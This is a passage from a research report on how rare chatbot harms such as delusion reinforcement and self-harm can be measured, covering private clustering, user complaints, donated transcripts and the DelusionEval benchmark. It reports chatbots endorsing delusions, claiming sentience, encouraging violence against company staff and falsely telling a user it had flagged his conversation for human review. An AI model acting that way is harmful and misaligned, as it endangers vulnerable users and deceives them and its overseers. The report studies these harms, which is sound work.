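Language models preferred Urania's private summaries to the simplified Clio's 62–70% of the time. This is limited evidence that the private summaries are better, because a broad description can seem better while leaving out the point. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A conversation about a secret mission could end up under an equally bland heading if the keyword list has no suitable word.

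Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), also at Google, found in *Calliope* that Urania's quality drops rapidly when ε is small. Their replacement builds topics directly from noisy keyword counts, without embeddings, so tighter privacy produces broader topics instead of incoherent ones. If no keyword survives the noise, a model generates topics from its general knowledge. Those topics may look reasonable, but their names are not based on the conversations.

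Google has used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images in early 2026. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. The total ε was at most 0.04, a very strong privacy guarantee.

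This shows that strict privacy can work at scale, at least for common features. For example, about 80% of the conversations in the social and viral clusters involved people, but humour and meme formats were too rare to register in the marketing clusters. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the model's labels against the conversations, and they describe the results as directional, not precise.

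### One conversation or one user

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, but most people have more than one. If each conversation can multiply an observer's odds by e^0.04, 100 conversations from the same user can multiply them by e^4, or about 55. A 1% suspicion about that user could rise to 36%. People caught up in a delusion may talk to a chatbot for hours every day, so the users with the most sensitive conversations can have the weakest protection.

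*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) protects whole users by limiting how much each one can add to the totals. The system combines everything a user contributed, scales it down if it exceeds a fixed cap, and then adds noise. With a cap of one, the noise is the same as for a single conversation, and with a cap of ten it has to be ten times as large.

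The cap also changes what the figures measure. With a cap of one, a user who received 30 harmful replies counts the same as a user who received one, so the result is closer to a count of affected people. This is useful for estimating prevalence, but it hides how much of the harm falls on a few users.

### What a minimum of 50 removes

If a study samples 250,000 conversations and publishes only clusters of at least 50, any pattern found in fewer than 0.02% of conversations will usually be missing from the published results. An event that happens once in 100,000 conversations would produce two or three cases, far too few for a cluster.

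The published rates of harm are mostly below this threshold. At the rate that OpenAI's researchers found for GPT-5.4, about 13 of the 250,000 conversations would contain a sampled reply that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. About 190 cases of severe reality distortion potential are expected in a sample this size, but if they were split evenly among surveillance, prophecy, miracle cures and secret missions, each cluster would have 47 or 48 conversations and the system would publish none of them.

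Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish. A merged cluster's total may include the harmful conversations even though its description is mainly about something else.

A small test suggests how much a minimum cluster size can remove. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted identifying strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 invented conversations and published summaries that quoted from them. Without protection, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. A minimum size of 25, combined with software that deletes email addresses and similar text, stopped every measured leak. It also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, removing 41% of the topics. The remaining clusters contained 93% of the planted strings, so they probably still covered most of the conversations.

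Private keyword discovery has a similar threshold, which rises as ε falls. With five keywords per conversation and a δ of one in a million, under Liu and colleagues' formula, a new keyword must appear in roughly 8 conversations at an ε of 10, 66 at an ε of 1, and 541 at an ε of 0.1. In one version of Urania, a model then cuts the remaining keywords to about 200, with instructions to favour common and representative words, so it could cut a word that identifies a rare harm even if that word passed the threshold.

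The results of multiple-choice questions sometimes reveal a count that was suppressed for falling below a minimum. If 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy breach unless it exposes someone. A researcher could recover a suppressed count of delusion reinforcement in the same way.

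### Three ways to recover rare cases

If an event occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 5 million would contain 50 cases on average, and a sample of 6.3 million would have a 95% chance of containing at least 50. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio, processing 5 million conversations would cost about $2,450, so money is not the obstacle. The cases would still have to fall into one cluster, and with a larger sample, each published cluster could describe a narrower group. If the company has 500 million conversations, a cluster of 50 represents about 100,000 of them when the sample is 250,000, but only 5,000 when the sample is 5 million.

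A company could run a classifier on 10 million conversations and cluster only those it flags. With 100 real cases, a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%, the filter would pass on 80 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. A cluster of 50 is then realistic. But the company has to know roughly what it is looking for, and being in the filtered sample suggests something sensitive about a user. The sample would also contain around 1,000 conversations, the size at which Annamalai and colleagues' attack worked best. However, they hid the target in a random mixture of conversations, and it might be harder to isolate one target among many similar cases.

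**A noisy count of a predefined label.** A company can skip clustering and publish the number of conversations a classifier flagged, plus noise. The noise depends on ε and not on the size of the sample, so it matters less and less as the sample grows. Here is how it compares with the number of real cases for the same one-in-100,000 event:

| Conversations | Expected cases | Typical noise at ε = 1 | Typical noise at ε = 0.1 |
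|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 5 million | 50 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1.4 | 14 |

At this scale, classifier errors distort the count much more than privacy noise does. In the example with 10 million conversations, false alarms would add about 1,000 to the count, compared with noise of 14 at an ε of 0.1. Predefined labels also allow a company to compare one quarter with the next, which Razeghi notes is difficult with clusters. A company that wants 20 such counts has to either divide its privacy budget among them, which makes each one noisier, or accept a larger total ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

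Predefined labels still miss unforeseen harms. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines private discovery with categories generated by a model to fill the gaps. In the paper's tests on invented conversations at an ε of 1, reports based on Urania's output contained only 17.7% of the findings they should have. Reports based on SHIP contained substantially more, and on WildChat they contained 84–89%. Chen and colleagues warn that the way they built the correct answers may favour SHIP.

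SHIP did badly when the pattern was a sequence. When it was used to record how conversations moved from one topic to another, it lost the longer paths, because each exact path was rare even when its individual topics were common. For the same reason, SHIP might report practical questions, flattery and delusions without showing that conversations moved from one to the next.

### Does stronger protection hide rare harm?

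The argument that privacy protection hides rare harms begins with its purpose, which is to stop any one conversation from having much effect on what a company publishes. Differential privacy does this by definition. A minimum cluster size roughly does it too, although the planting attack shows that a single conversation can decide whether a cluster appears.

If a rare harm affects only a few conversations, the results must look almost the same whether or not the harm is present. With an ε of 0.04 and three cases, no result can be more than 13% more likely with the harm than without it, and no analysis of the results can get around that limit. With 100 cases, a result can be up to 55 times as likely with the harm as without it, so a clear signal is possible.

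Whether privacy noise hides a rare harm depends on the number of cases, not their rate. At ChatGPT's size, even a one-in-100,000 harm produces 12,000 cases a week, and noise of 14 would barely change that total. A large company can therefore get a useful count of a known harm while strongly protecting privacy. The argument that privacy protection hides rare harms is much stronger for a small service, for a small group of users within a large one, and for a new kind of harm that has to stand out in the data before anyone can define it.

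The last premise, that nobody can look behind the published results, is true of outside researchers, but a company can apply strict privacy protection to what it releases and still investigate individual cases internally. Anthropic already relaxes Clio's privacy steps for staff who enforce its policies. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company also passes aggregated data about rule-breaking from research studies to its safeguards team. Strict protection of published results therefore widens the gap between what the company can know and what outsiders can check.

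A single severe case will never show up in a total with strong privacy protection, however large the sample. It will be discovered only if someone at the company finds the conversation, or if the user or a relative reports it.

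## Reports from users and families

A report from a user or relative can reveal a single severe case, however rare the harm, and it often includes what happened to the person afterwards. But the people worst affected are often the least able to report, and few reports are independently checked.

### Where people send reports

The easiest way to report a bad reply is to click a thumbs-down or report button in the app. This feedback goes to developers, who do not routinely publish how much of it concerns delusions or self-harm. Sharma and colleagues analysed only a sample of rated Claude conversations, and a model classified them.

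Users can also write to customer support, but some get no answer. *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm* reports that several people complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI. The article cites Wired's finding that at least seven complaints since November 2022 blamed ChatGPT for severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises.

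Only a minority of complaints to the FTC about AI chatbots describe the kind of serious harm this report covers. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* counted 93 complaints about ChatGPT in one year, including trouble cancelling subscriptions and cleaning advice that burned someone's skin. One came from a parent whose son was having a delusional breakdown. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 complaints about major AI companies in 2025. The two counts overlap, so they cannot be added. The FTC uses complaints to decide what to investigate but does not respond to each one, and FedScoop could not verify the complaints.

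Some complaints are hard to interpret. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a file of the original texts, one user accuses ChatGPT of four "waves" of threats, including images of the user being killed. It is unclear from the complaint alone whether this was a real malfunction, a misunderstanding or a persecutory belief. Another serious complaint is about losing a chatbot rather than receiving a harmful reply. The user described shaking uncontrollably after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that had seemed to be helping.

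Brooks helped found the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have had delusional spirals with chatbots, after his own three-week delusion. It had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). By late March it had collected stories from 22 countries, including reports of 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests, according to a Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News. These figures are based on what people told the group. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes Brooks and others triaging new members, but triage does not confirm a diagnosis. The group also passes chat logs to researchers.

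Incident databases consist mostly of news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related headlines from around the world. A model writes the summaries and explains why each entry counts as an incident. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), covers several suicides and a murder. Another, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, records a study of 54,000 Danish patients as one incident. The number of entries is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people came to harm.

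Journalists can investigate a case in more depth. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, screened 214 news articles and found 71 that described a specific case, covering 36 cases in total. Of the 61 articles for which they recorded the type of evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony and seven on legal complaints. Only one relied on police or medical documents. They did not check the cases themselves.

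### Harmful conversations that users like

A man who believes his neighbours are signalling to each other about him may be relieved when a chatbot agrees with him. He has no reason to report the reply, and may give it a thumbs up. If a user dies, only other people can report what happened, and they may not know that the user had talked to a chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of this problem in users' ratings of Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher rate of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. This was true across all the subjects people discussed.

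Approval was also above average when users said they had adopted a false belief, but well below average when the distortion had affected their value judgements or actions, such as when they had sent a message Claude wrote for them. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs they used to identify these cases often included regret, which would explain the lower ratings.

Thumbs-down ratings are a reasonable way to detect harm that users notice, but a poor way to detect delusion reinforcement. If users give a thumbs-down to 20% of all rated conversations but only 15% of those that reinforce a delusion, a safety team that reads only thumbs-down conversations will find a quarter fewer cases per 1,000 conversations than a team that picks rated conversations at random. Training the model to earn thumbs-ups could also make the problem worse.

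The evidence is indirect, because the study's categories are much broader than delusions. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some harmless part of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

Some people report harm after they recover. When Brooks came out of his delusion, he told ChatGPT that he felt betrayed. Another man, Jim, had a mental health crisis while using Grok and learned about the Human Line Project only months later, according to the Pulitzer Center. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Relatives who know what the chatbot has been writing can report sooner, as the parent who wrote to the FTC did.

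Complaints are more effective when a problem affects many people who dislike it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it too agreeable. Users posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these complaints succeeded partly because the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread on Twitter. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing "spiritual delusions", some of which had developed over weeks, but their posts led to no comparable public response from OpenAI at the time.

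### How news coverage creates reports and duplicates

Jim and James both found the Human Line Project through news articles. James contacted the group after reading about Brooks in the New York Times and later became one of its moderators. Reports may rise after a prominent article because more people know where to report, even if harmful conversations have not become more common.

Lawsuits also affect which cases journalists cover. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues had information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A legal complaint gives journalists documents and named people to write about. Lawsuits also draw their attention to deaths, because families are more likely to sue over a death than over a delusion that ended after a week.

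A single death can lead to an FTC complaint, a lawsuit, dozens of articles and several database entries. The FTC complaints that FedScoop obtained had no names, so researchers cannot easily match them to other sources. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* (2025) and another entry from four months later both cover suicides, homicide and psychosis, and may include the same deaths.

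Chung and colleagues gave each case an identifier so they could count it once, but they still calculated their percentages from the number of articles. They report that 35 of 61 "cases" were suicide deaths, even though the review contains only 36 cases. A death covered in ten articles therefore counts ten times as much as a hospital admission covered in one.

Duplicates can then enter the medical literature. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases, lists Chung and colleagues' entire review as "Case 13". Someone who combines the two reviews could count the same people twice.

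### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Besides duplicates, the number of reports can rise because more people use chatbots, because users come to harm more often, or because a larger share of those harmed report it.

The Human Line Project's March figures include 90 hospitalisations. If one in ten people hospitalised after a delusional spiral contacted the group, there were about 900 such people, but if only one in 1,000 did, there were about 90,000. The tiny percentage produced by dividing 90 by the number of chatbot users would not be a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases are missing.

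Reports are also poor evidence that one chatbot is more dangerous than another. ChatGPT appeared in 51 of Chung and colleagues' 71 articles, but it has more users than most of its competitors. All ten articles about Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, involved minors. This could reflect the age of its users, the danger of its replies or journalists' interest in cases involving children.

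### How drug regulators use reports

Drug regulators also receive reports of harm without knowing how many people took the drug. They use these reports mainly to find possible problems, which they then investigate with other data.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* distinguishes adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is a medical problem that follows the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. It is called an adverse drug reaction when there is reason to suspect the medicine. A reporting system for adverse events can therefore accept a report before anyone has shown what caused the problem.

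Analysts then count how often each drug appears with each event, as *SurVigilance* (2025) describes. A common method compares the share of one drug's reports that mention an event with the share for all other drugs. Here is how that would work with invented reports about chatbots:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total | Share reporting delusions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot A | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
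| All other chatbots | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 | 1% |

Delusions are five times as common among the reports about chatbot A. This comparison does not require knowing how many users there are, but it requires reports about ordinary problems, such as billing and wrong answers. A database that accepts only severe harms lacks those reports.

Publicity can still distort the result. If a newspaper links chatbot A to delusions and 50 more of its users come forward, the share rises to 9.5%, although the chatbot has not changed. A high ratio is therefore only a reason to investigate.

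To test whether a drug is causing a reported harm, regulators need data on people who took it and had no problem. In the United States, they can get this from the Sentinel System, which draws on insurance claims and health records. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) lists the system among the main tools for monitoring psychiatric drugs and notes that the side effects of these drugs are often subjective, slow to appear and hard to separate from the illness itself. Harm from chatbots is often hard to identify for the same reasons.

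Detailed reports can also show who is at risk. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of reports to VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, helped show that the cases were concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex.

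### What a chatbot report would need to contain

The US drug database FAERS records the patient's details, the drug, the reason for taking it, the reaction, the outcome and the source of the report, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). A chatbot report could follow the same structure:

| Information | Why investigators need it |
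|---|---|
| Product, model version and settings | To link the harm to a particular version |
| Dates of use and of first symptoms | To see which came first |
| Age, previous illness, medication and reason for use | To consider other explanations |
| Full transcript | To tell a harmful reply from a distress marker |
| Outcome, and who confirmed it | To separate medical records from personal accounts |
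| Who is reporting, and how they heard of the system | To detect reports prompted by publicity |
| Case number | To remove duplicates |

The model version matters because developers often change a model without changing the product's name. The agreeable version of GPT-4o was available for about a week, so a report of "ChatGPT, spring 2025" would not show whether the user had talked to it. Few users know which version they have, but the app could add it to the report automatically.

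Users may delete the transcript of a harmful conversation. One person told the FTC that, during a conversation about the death of their son, ChatGPT had confessed to making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The user was so disturbed that they deleted every conversation and kept only screenshots. Screenshots may leave out earlier messages that an investigator would need to understand the reply.

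### Proposals for a reporting system

Several groups have proposed such a system since 2025. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes requiring reports only for narrowly defined severe events and making the rest voluntary, because a broader requirement could overwhelm the system with poor reports or discourage companies from cooperating. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses government-run reporting with examples from vaccines, aviation and cybersecurity. In 2026, the American Medical Association asked Congress to require safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for chatbots, according to MedCity News (2026).

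Medical regulation already covers some products. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has issued guidance on adverse events for makers of digital mental health technologies (*Report on adverse event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies*). But most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one not sold as a treatment. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*.

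The proposals differ on who should report. The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a federal database to which companies would report incidents (Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*). That database would miss harms the companies do not know about. Dai and colleagues would also accept reports from users and, in some versions of their proposal, from people close to them. In one of their examples, someone reports that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. Such a report could reveal a delusion while the user still believes it.

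Collecting reports is not enough if nobody looks for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law prompted by patterns in its database. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they also knew of no public system in mainstream use that collected individual reports about an AI product and analysed them together.

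A developer could run the reporting system, since it knows which model each person used and can fix or withdraw that model, but it could also ignore the results. An independent organisation could put pressure on the developer, but without access to the company's records it would have to rely on transcripts that users and families were willing to share.

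## Transcripts donated by people who were harmed

Outside researchers can read complete conversations without the company's help if users or bereaved families donate them. These transcripts contain the chatbot's exact words, which most complaints only describe, and can cover months of use. But few people donate them, and most who do already believe the chatbot caused harm.

### How a private chat becomes research data

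ChatGPT lets users download their history as a data file. Moore and colleagues collected such files through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. The survey asked people to describe their experience and upload their chats. Every question was optional, and only four participants gave their age and gender. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details, with the users' consent, before passing the logs on.

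ChatGPT's export file records when each message was sent and which model wrote each reply, so researchers can link a harmful reply to a particular model. A PDF or Word copy usually lacks this information. The export also stores each conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for a new reply. Moore and colleagues analysed one branch per conversation, normally the one the user had ended on. If a user kept asking for new replies until the chatbot agreed with a delusion, the study's data might contain only the reply that agreed. The study also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can influence a reply.

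Moore and colleagues used software to find names, email addresses and phone numbers and replace them with invented ones. This may not protect participants whose stories have appeared in the press, because a reader could match a quotation to a news article. The logs can also contain private information about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part. The researchers did not release the full logs, so others cannot repeat the whole analysis.

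One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The dead cannot consent to a study or withdraw from it. US federal research rules also define a human subject as a living individual, so the usual protections may not cover this participant. A university review board approved the study, but the study's ethics statement describes no separate procedure for this log. A board could still ask who had the right to share the log and whether the participant had left any wishes about their messages.

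### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in other languages, files they could not easily process, and logs that showed no sign of delusions, which left a final sample of 19 people. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine discussed the chatbot's supposed sentience. Journalists had confirmed some of the events described in the logs, but the researchers had no medical records or official diagnoses for most participants.

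The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and developed 28 codes, or labels for features of a single message, such as the chatbot dismissing counterevidence or the user expressing isolation. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes, but 9 for those about suicide and violence and for a few others.

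To test the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. For every code, they used ten messages that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. The model matched the majority's label 77.9% of the time. Given how often the model and the majority each answered "yes", they would have agreed 48.9% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

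kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The model's agreement with the majority label was 0.566, compared with 0.613 for agreement among the three people. The model therefore did almost as well as a human reader, although the comparison slightly favours it because a majority label is usually more reliable than one person's.

The randomly chosen messages are a better guide to whether the model overcounts. Across all the codes, people found the relevant feature in 25 of these 280 messages, while the model found it in 49. The model's shares could therefore be about twice as high as a human reader's would be, but its reliability varied greatly from code to code:

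| Feature | How common | Model's flags that most human readers confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot calls the user or chat hugely significant | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
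| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 106 messages | 3 of 10 |

The most reliable of these findings is that the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied it was sentient in 18 of the 19 logs. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable, because people rejected most of the flags they checked.

The percentages are averages of the participants' individual rates. This prevents the longest log, which had 121,415 messages (31% of the total), from dominating the results as it would in a simple count. But it also gives the shortest log, with 125 messages, the same weight as the longest.

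After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after claims of sentience. Such replies from the chatbot may have kept people talking, but users who were already attached to it may have both prompted the replies and stayed longer.

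### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence towards others. They did not check all the unflagged messages, so they may have missed some cases, especially where users wrote in euphemisms.

After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, 33.3% and 17%.

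The figures for harmful replies are uncertain, because human readers confirmed only three of the ten flags they checked in the category of facilitating self-harm, and three of ten in the category of facilitating violence. The counts are also small, since 9.9% of 69 is about seven cases. Only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

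Individual replies can be alarming even if it is uncertain how common they are. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her at his side.

### Why the shares do not describe ordinary use

These participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers then removed logs without delusions. The 15.5% is therefore the average share of delusional messages among people already known to have had a delusional spiral, and does not measure how many chatbot users have one.

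In these logs, the chatbot endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of its messages, more than 5,000 times the rate that Williams and colleagues found in ordinary GPT-5.4 traffic (5.2 per 100,000). The two studies used different definitions and mostly different models (81% of the donated chats were with GPT-4o), but most of the gap probably comes from which conversations each study examined.

The study also had no comparison group. Someone writing a fantasy novel for a year might receive just as much praise without becoming deluded. Moore and colleagues therefore warn against using their codes to separate delusional logs from ordinary ones.

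Researchers could collect ordinary histories for comparison. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues combined a survey of 168 people with 19,930 messages from users' ChatGPT histories. Participants in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 20,600 messages each, slightly more than that entire set. Applying the 28 codes to histories like these would show which features are unusual and which are common in chatbot conversations, but a fair comparison would need ordinary users who also talk to chatbots for hundreds of hours.

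### Replaying real conversations to newer models

Most of the donated chats were with a model that OpenAI has since replaced. In August 2026, Moore, Mock and colleagues used the chats to test newer models in *DelusionEval*. They cut conversations from 18 participants into excerpts of up to 20 messages and chose 589 that clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours and made sense without the earlier messages. Eight researchers checked the excerpts by hand for identifying details that software had missed.

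In each test, a model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then scores this reply for the relevant behaviour. For the next test, the researchers replace the new reply with the original chatbot's, so every model responds to the same messages.

The table shows how often each model's replies had four of the behaviours. The last row gives the original chatbots' replies.

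| Model | Endorses delusion | Claims sentience | Facilitates self-harm | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 1.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 3.0% | 25.4% |
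| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.8% | 24.2% | 0.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 7.0% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 was the best of these models at not endorsing delusions and at discouraging self-harm. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on three of the four measures, so larger models were not always safer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, rarely endorsed delusions but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a model can avoid harmful replies and still give little help in a crisis. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which the study did not test.

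The original replies are a misleading baseline for measuring progress because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, 85.4% of which endorsed delusions. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, 36.7% of its new replies did. Comparing GPT-5.4 with these new GPT-4o replies is fairer and still shows a large improvement, from 36.7% to 1.2%.

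Some harmful replies seem to occur because a model treats a real belief as fiction. One user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". Qwen3.5-397B wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but it continued what it treated as a role-play. It then told the user that this was the mission it was born for.

### The effect of a longer history

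The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with 350 earlier messages added to the standard excerpts. The share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Tests that start with an empty chat could therefore make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

Part of this increase may come from a change in the sample. Only excerpts from late in a long conversation have 350 earlier messages, so the 41.1% covers fewer conversations than the 30.0%. The self-harm excerpts came from only six participants. Some replies counted as failures may also be harmless, because the test scores every reply in an excerpt, including replies to messages that did not mention suicide.

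A separate analysis supports the finding after adjusting for how often the behaviour had already appeared in the conversation, since a model might imitate its earlier replies. For every 100 messages added, replies that discouraged self-harm or violence became about four percentage points less common, while delusional content became about four points more common. Conversation length had no clear effect on how often the model facilitated harm.

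### What a fixed history cannot show

Replaying the same history to every model makes the comparison fair, but the user cannot react to the new replies. Suppose a man says he has found a pattern in prime numbers, and the old chatbot calls him a genius. His next message thanks it for believing in him. A newer model might have pointed out his mistake and ended the matter there, but in the test it must still answer his thanks, so it may do worse than if it had handled the conversation from the start. A model could also do better in the test than in real use, where it might give in when the user pushes back.

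The tests also cannot measure how often harmful replies occur in ordinary use, because DelusionEval examines how models behave in conversations that have already gone badly wrong. Williams and colleagues could estimate a rate because they sampled ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

The researchers accessed the models through an API, a connection for software developers, rather than the apps most people use. An app can add its own instructions and memories of earlier chats, which may be another reason GPT-4o did better in the test than in the original conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two kinds of access directly and notes that researchers almost never test the apps.

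### OpenAI's classifiers and the Brooks transcript

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied Allan Brooks's chats with Brooks's permission, tested whether existing tools could have detected the problem. He ran classifiers that OpenAI had published as part of its study with MIT. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025) reports that the sample was 200 messages. If Adler chose them at random, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

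This is good evidence that OpenAI had the means to detect ChatGPT's excessive agreement with Brooks. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Adler as saying that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Adler's test is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have picked Brooks out from hundreds of millions of other users. Adler already knew that Brooks's conversation was harmful, so the test didn't measure false alarms. A chatbot may also agree constantly with someone who is right, or who only wants help with recipes. OpenAI could reduce false alarms by also looking for delusional content in the user's messages and for extreme use, such as the about 300 hours Brooks spent on his conversation.

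The transcript also revealed a problem that none of these classifiers covered. When Brooks realised that he had been misled, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it had no way to do this. Users who believe such a claim may see no need to report the harm themselves. Brooks did contact OpenAI's support staff, who sent generic replies, including advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

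Adler recommended that chatbots gently encourage users to end very long sessions and start new ones. DelusionEval's results with longer histories give this idea some support, but the study did not test whether starting a new session helps a person who is already deluded.

### Public collections of conversations

Researchers can also search public collections such as WildChat, whose users knew that their chats would be shared. Anyone can repeat an analysis of public data, but not of the full donated logs. However, people who know that strangers may read their messages may censor themselves or go elsewhere, as they may when developers monitor chats. The people who donated their logs had less reason to censor themselves because they decided to share them only afterwards.

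Moore, Mock and colleagues write that existing collections of general chatbot use lack the topics and emotional dynamics found in their logs. They present this as background and do not report searching WildChat or any similar collection for delusions or self-harm encouragement.

Such a search would be practical. At the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, researchers who graded one reply from each of a million public conversations would find about 52 replies that reinforced delusions or similar beliefs. If they found only five, private conversations could still be much more dangerous, because the people most at risk may avoid a service that publishes their chats.

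## Clinicians' case reports and health records

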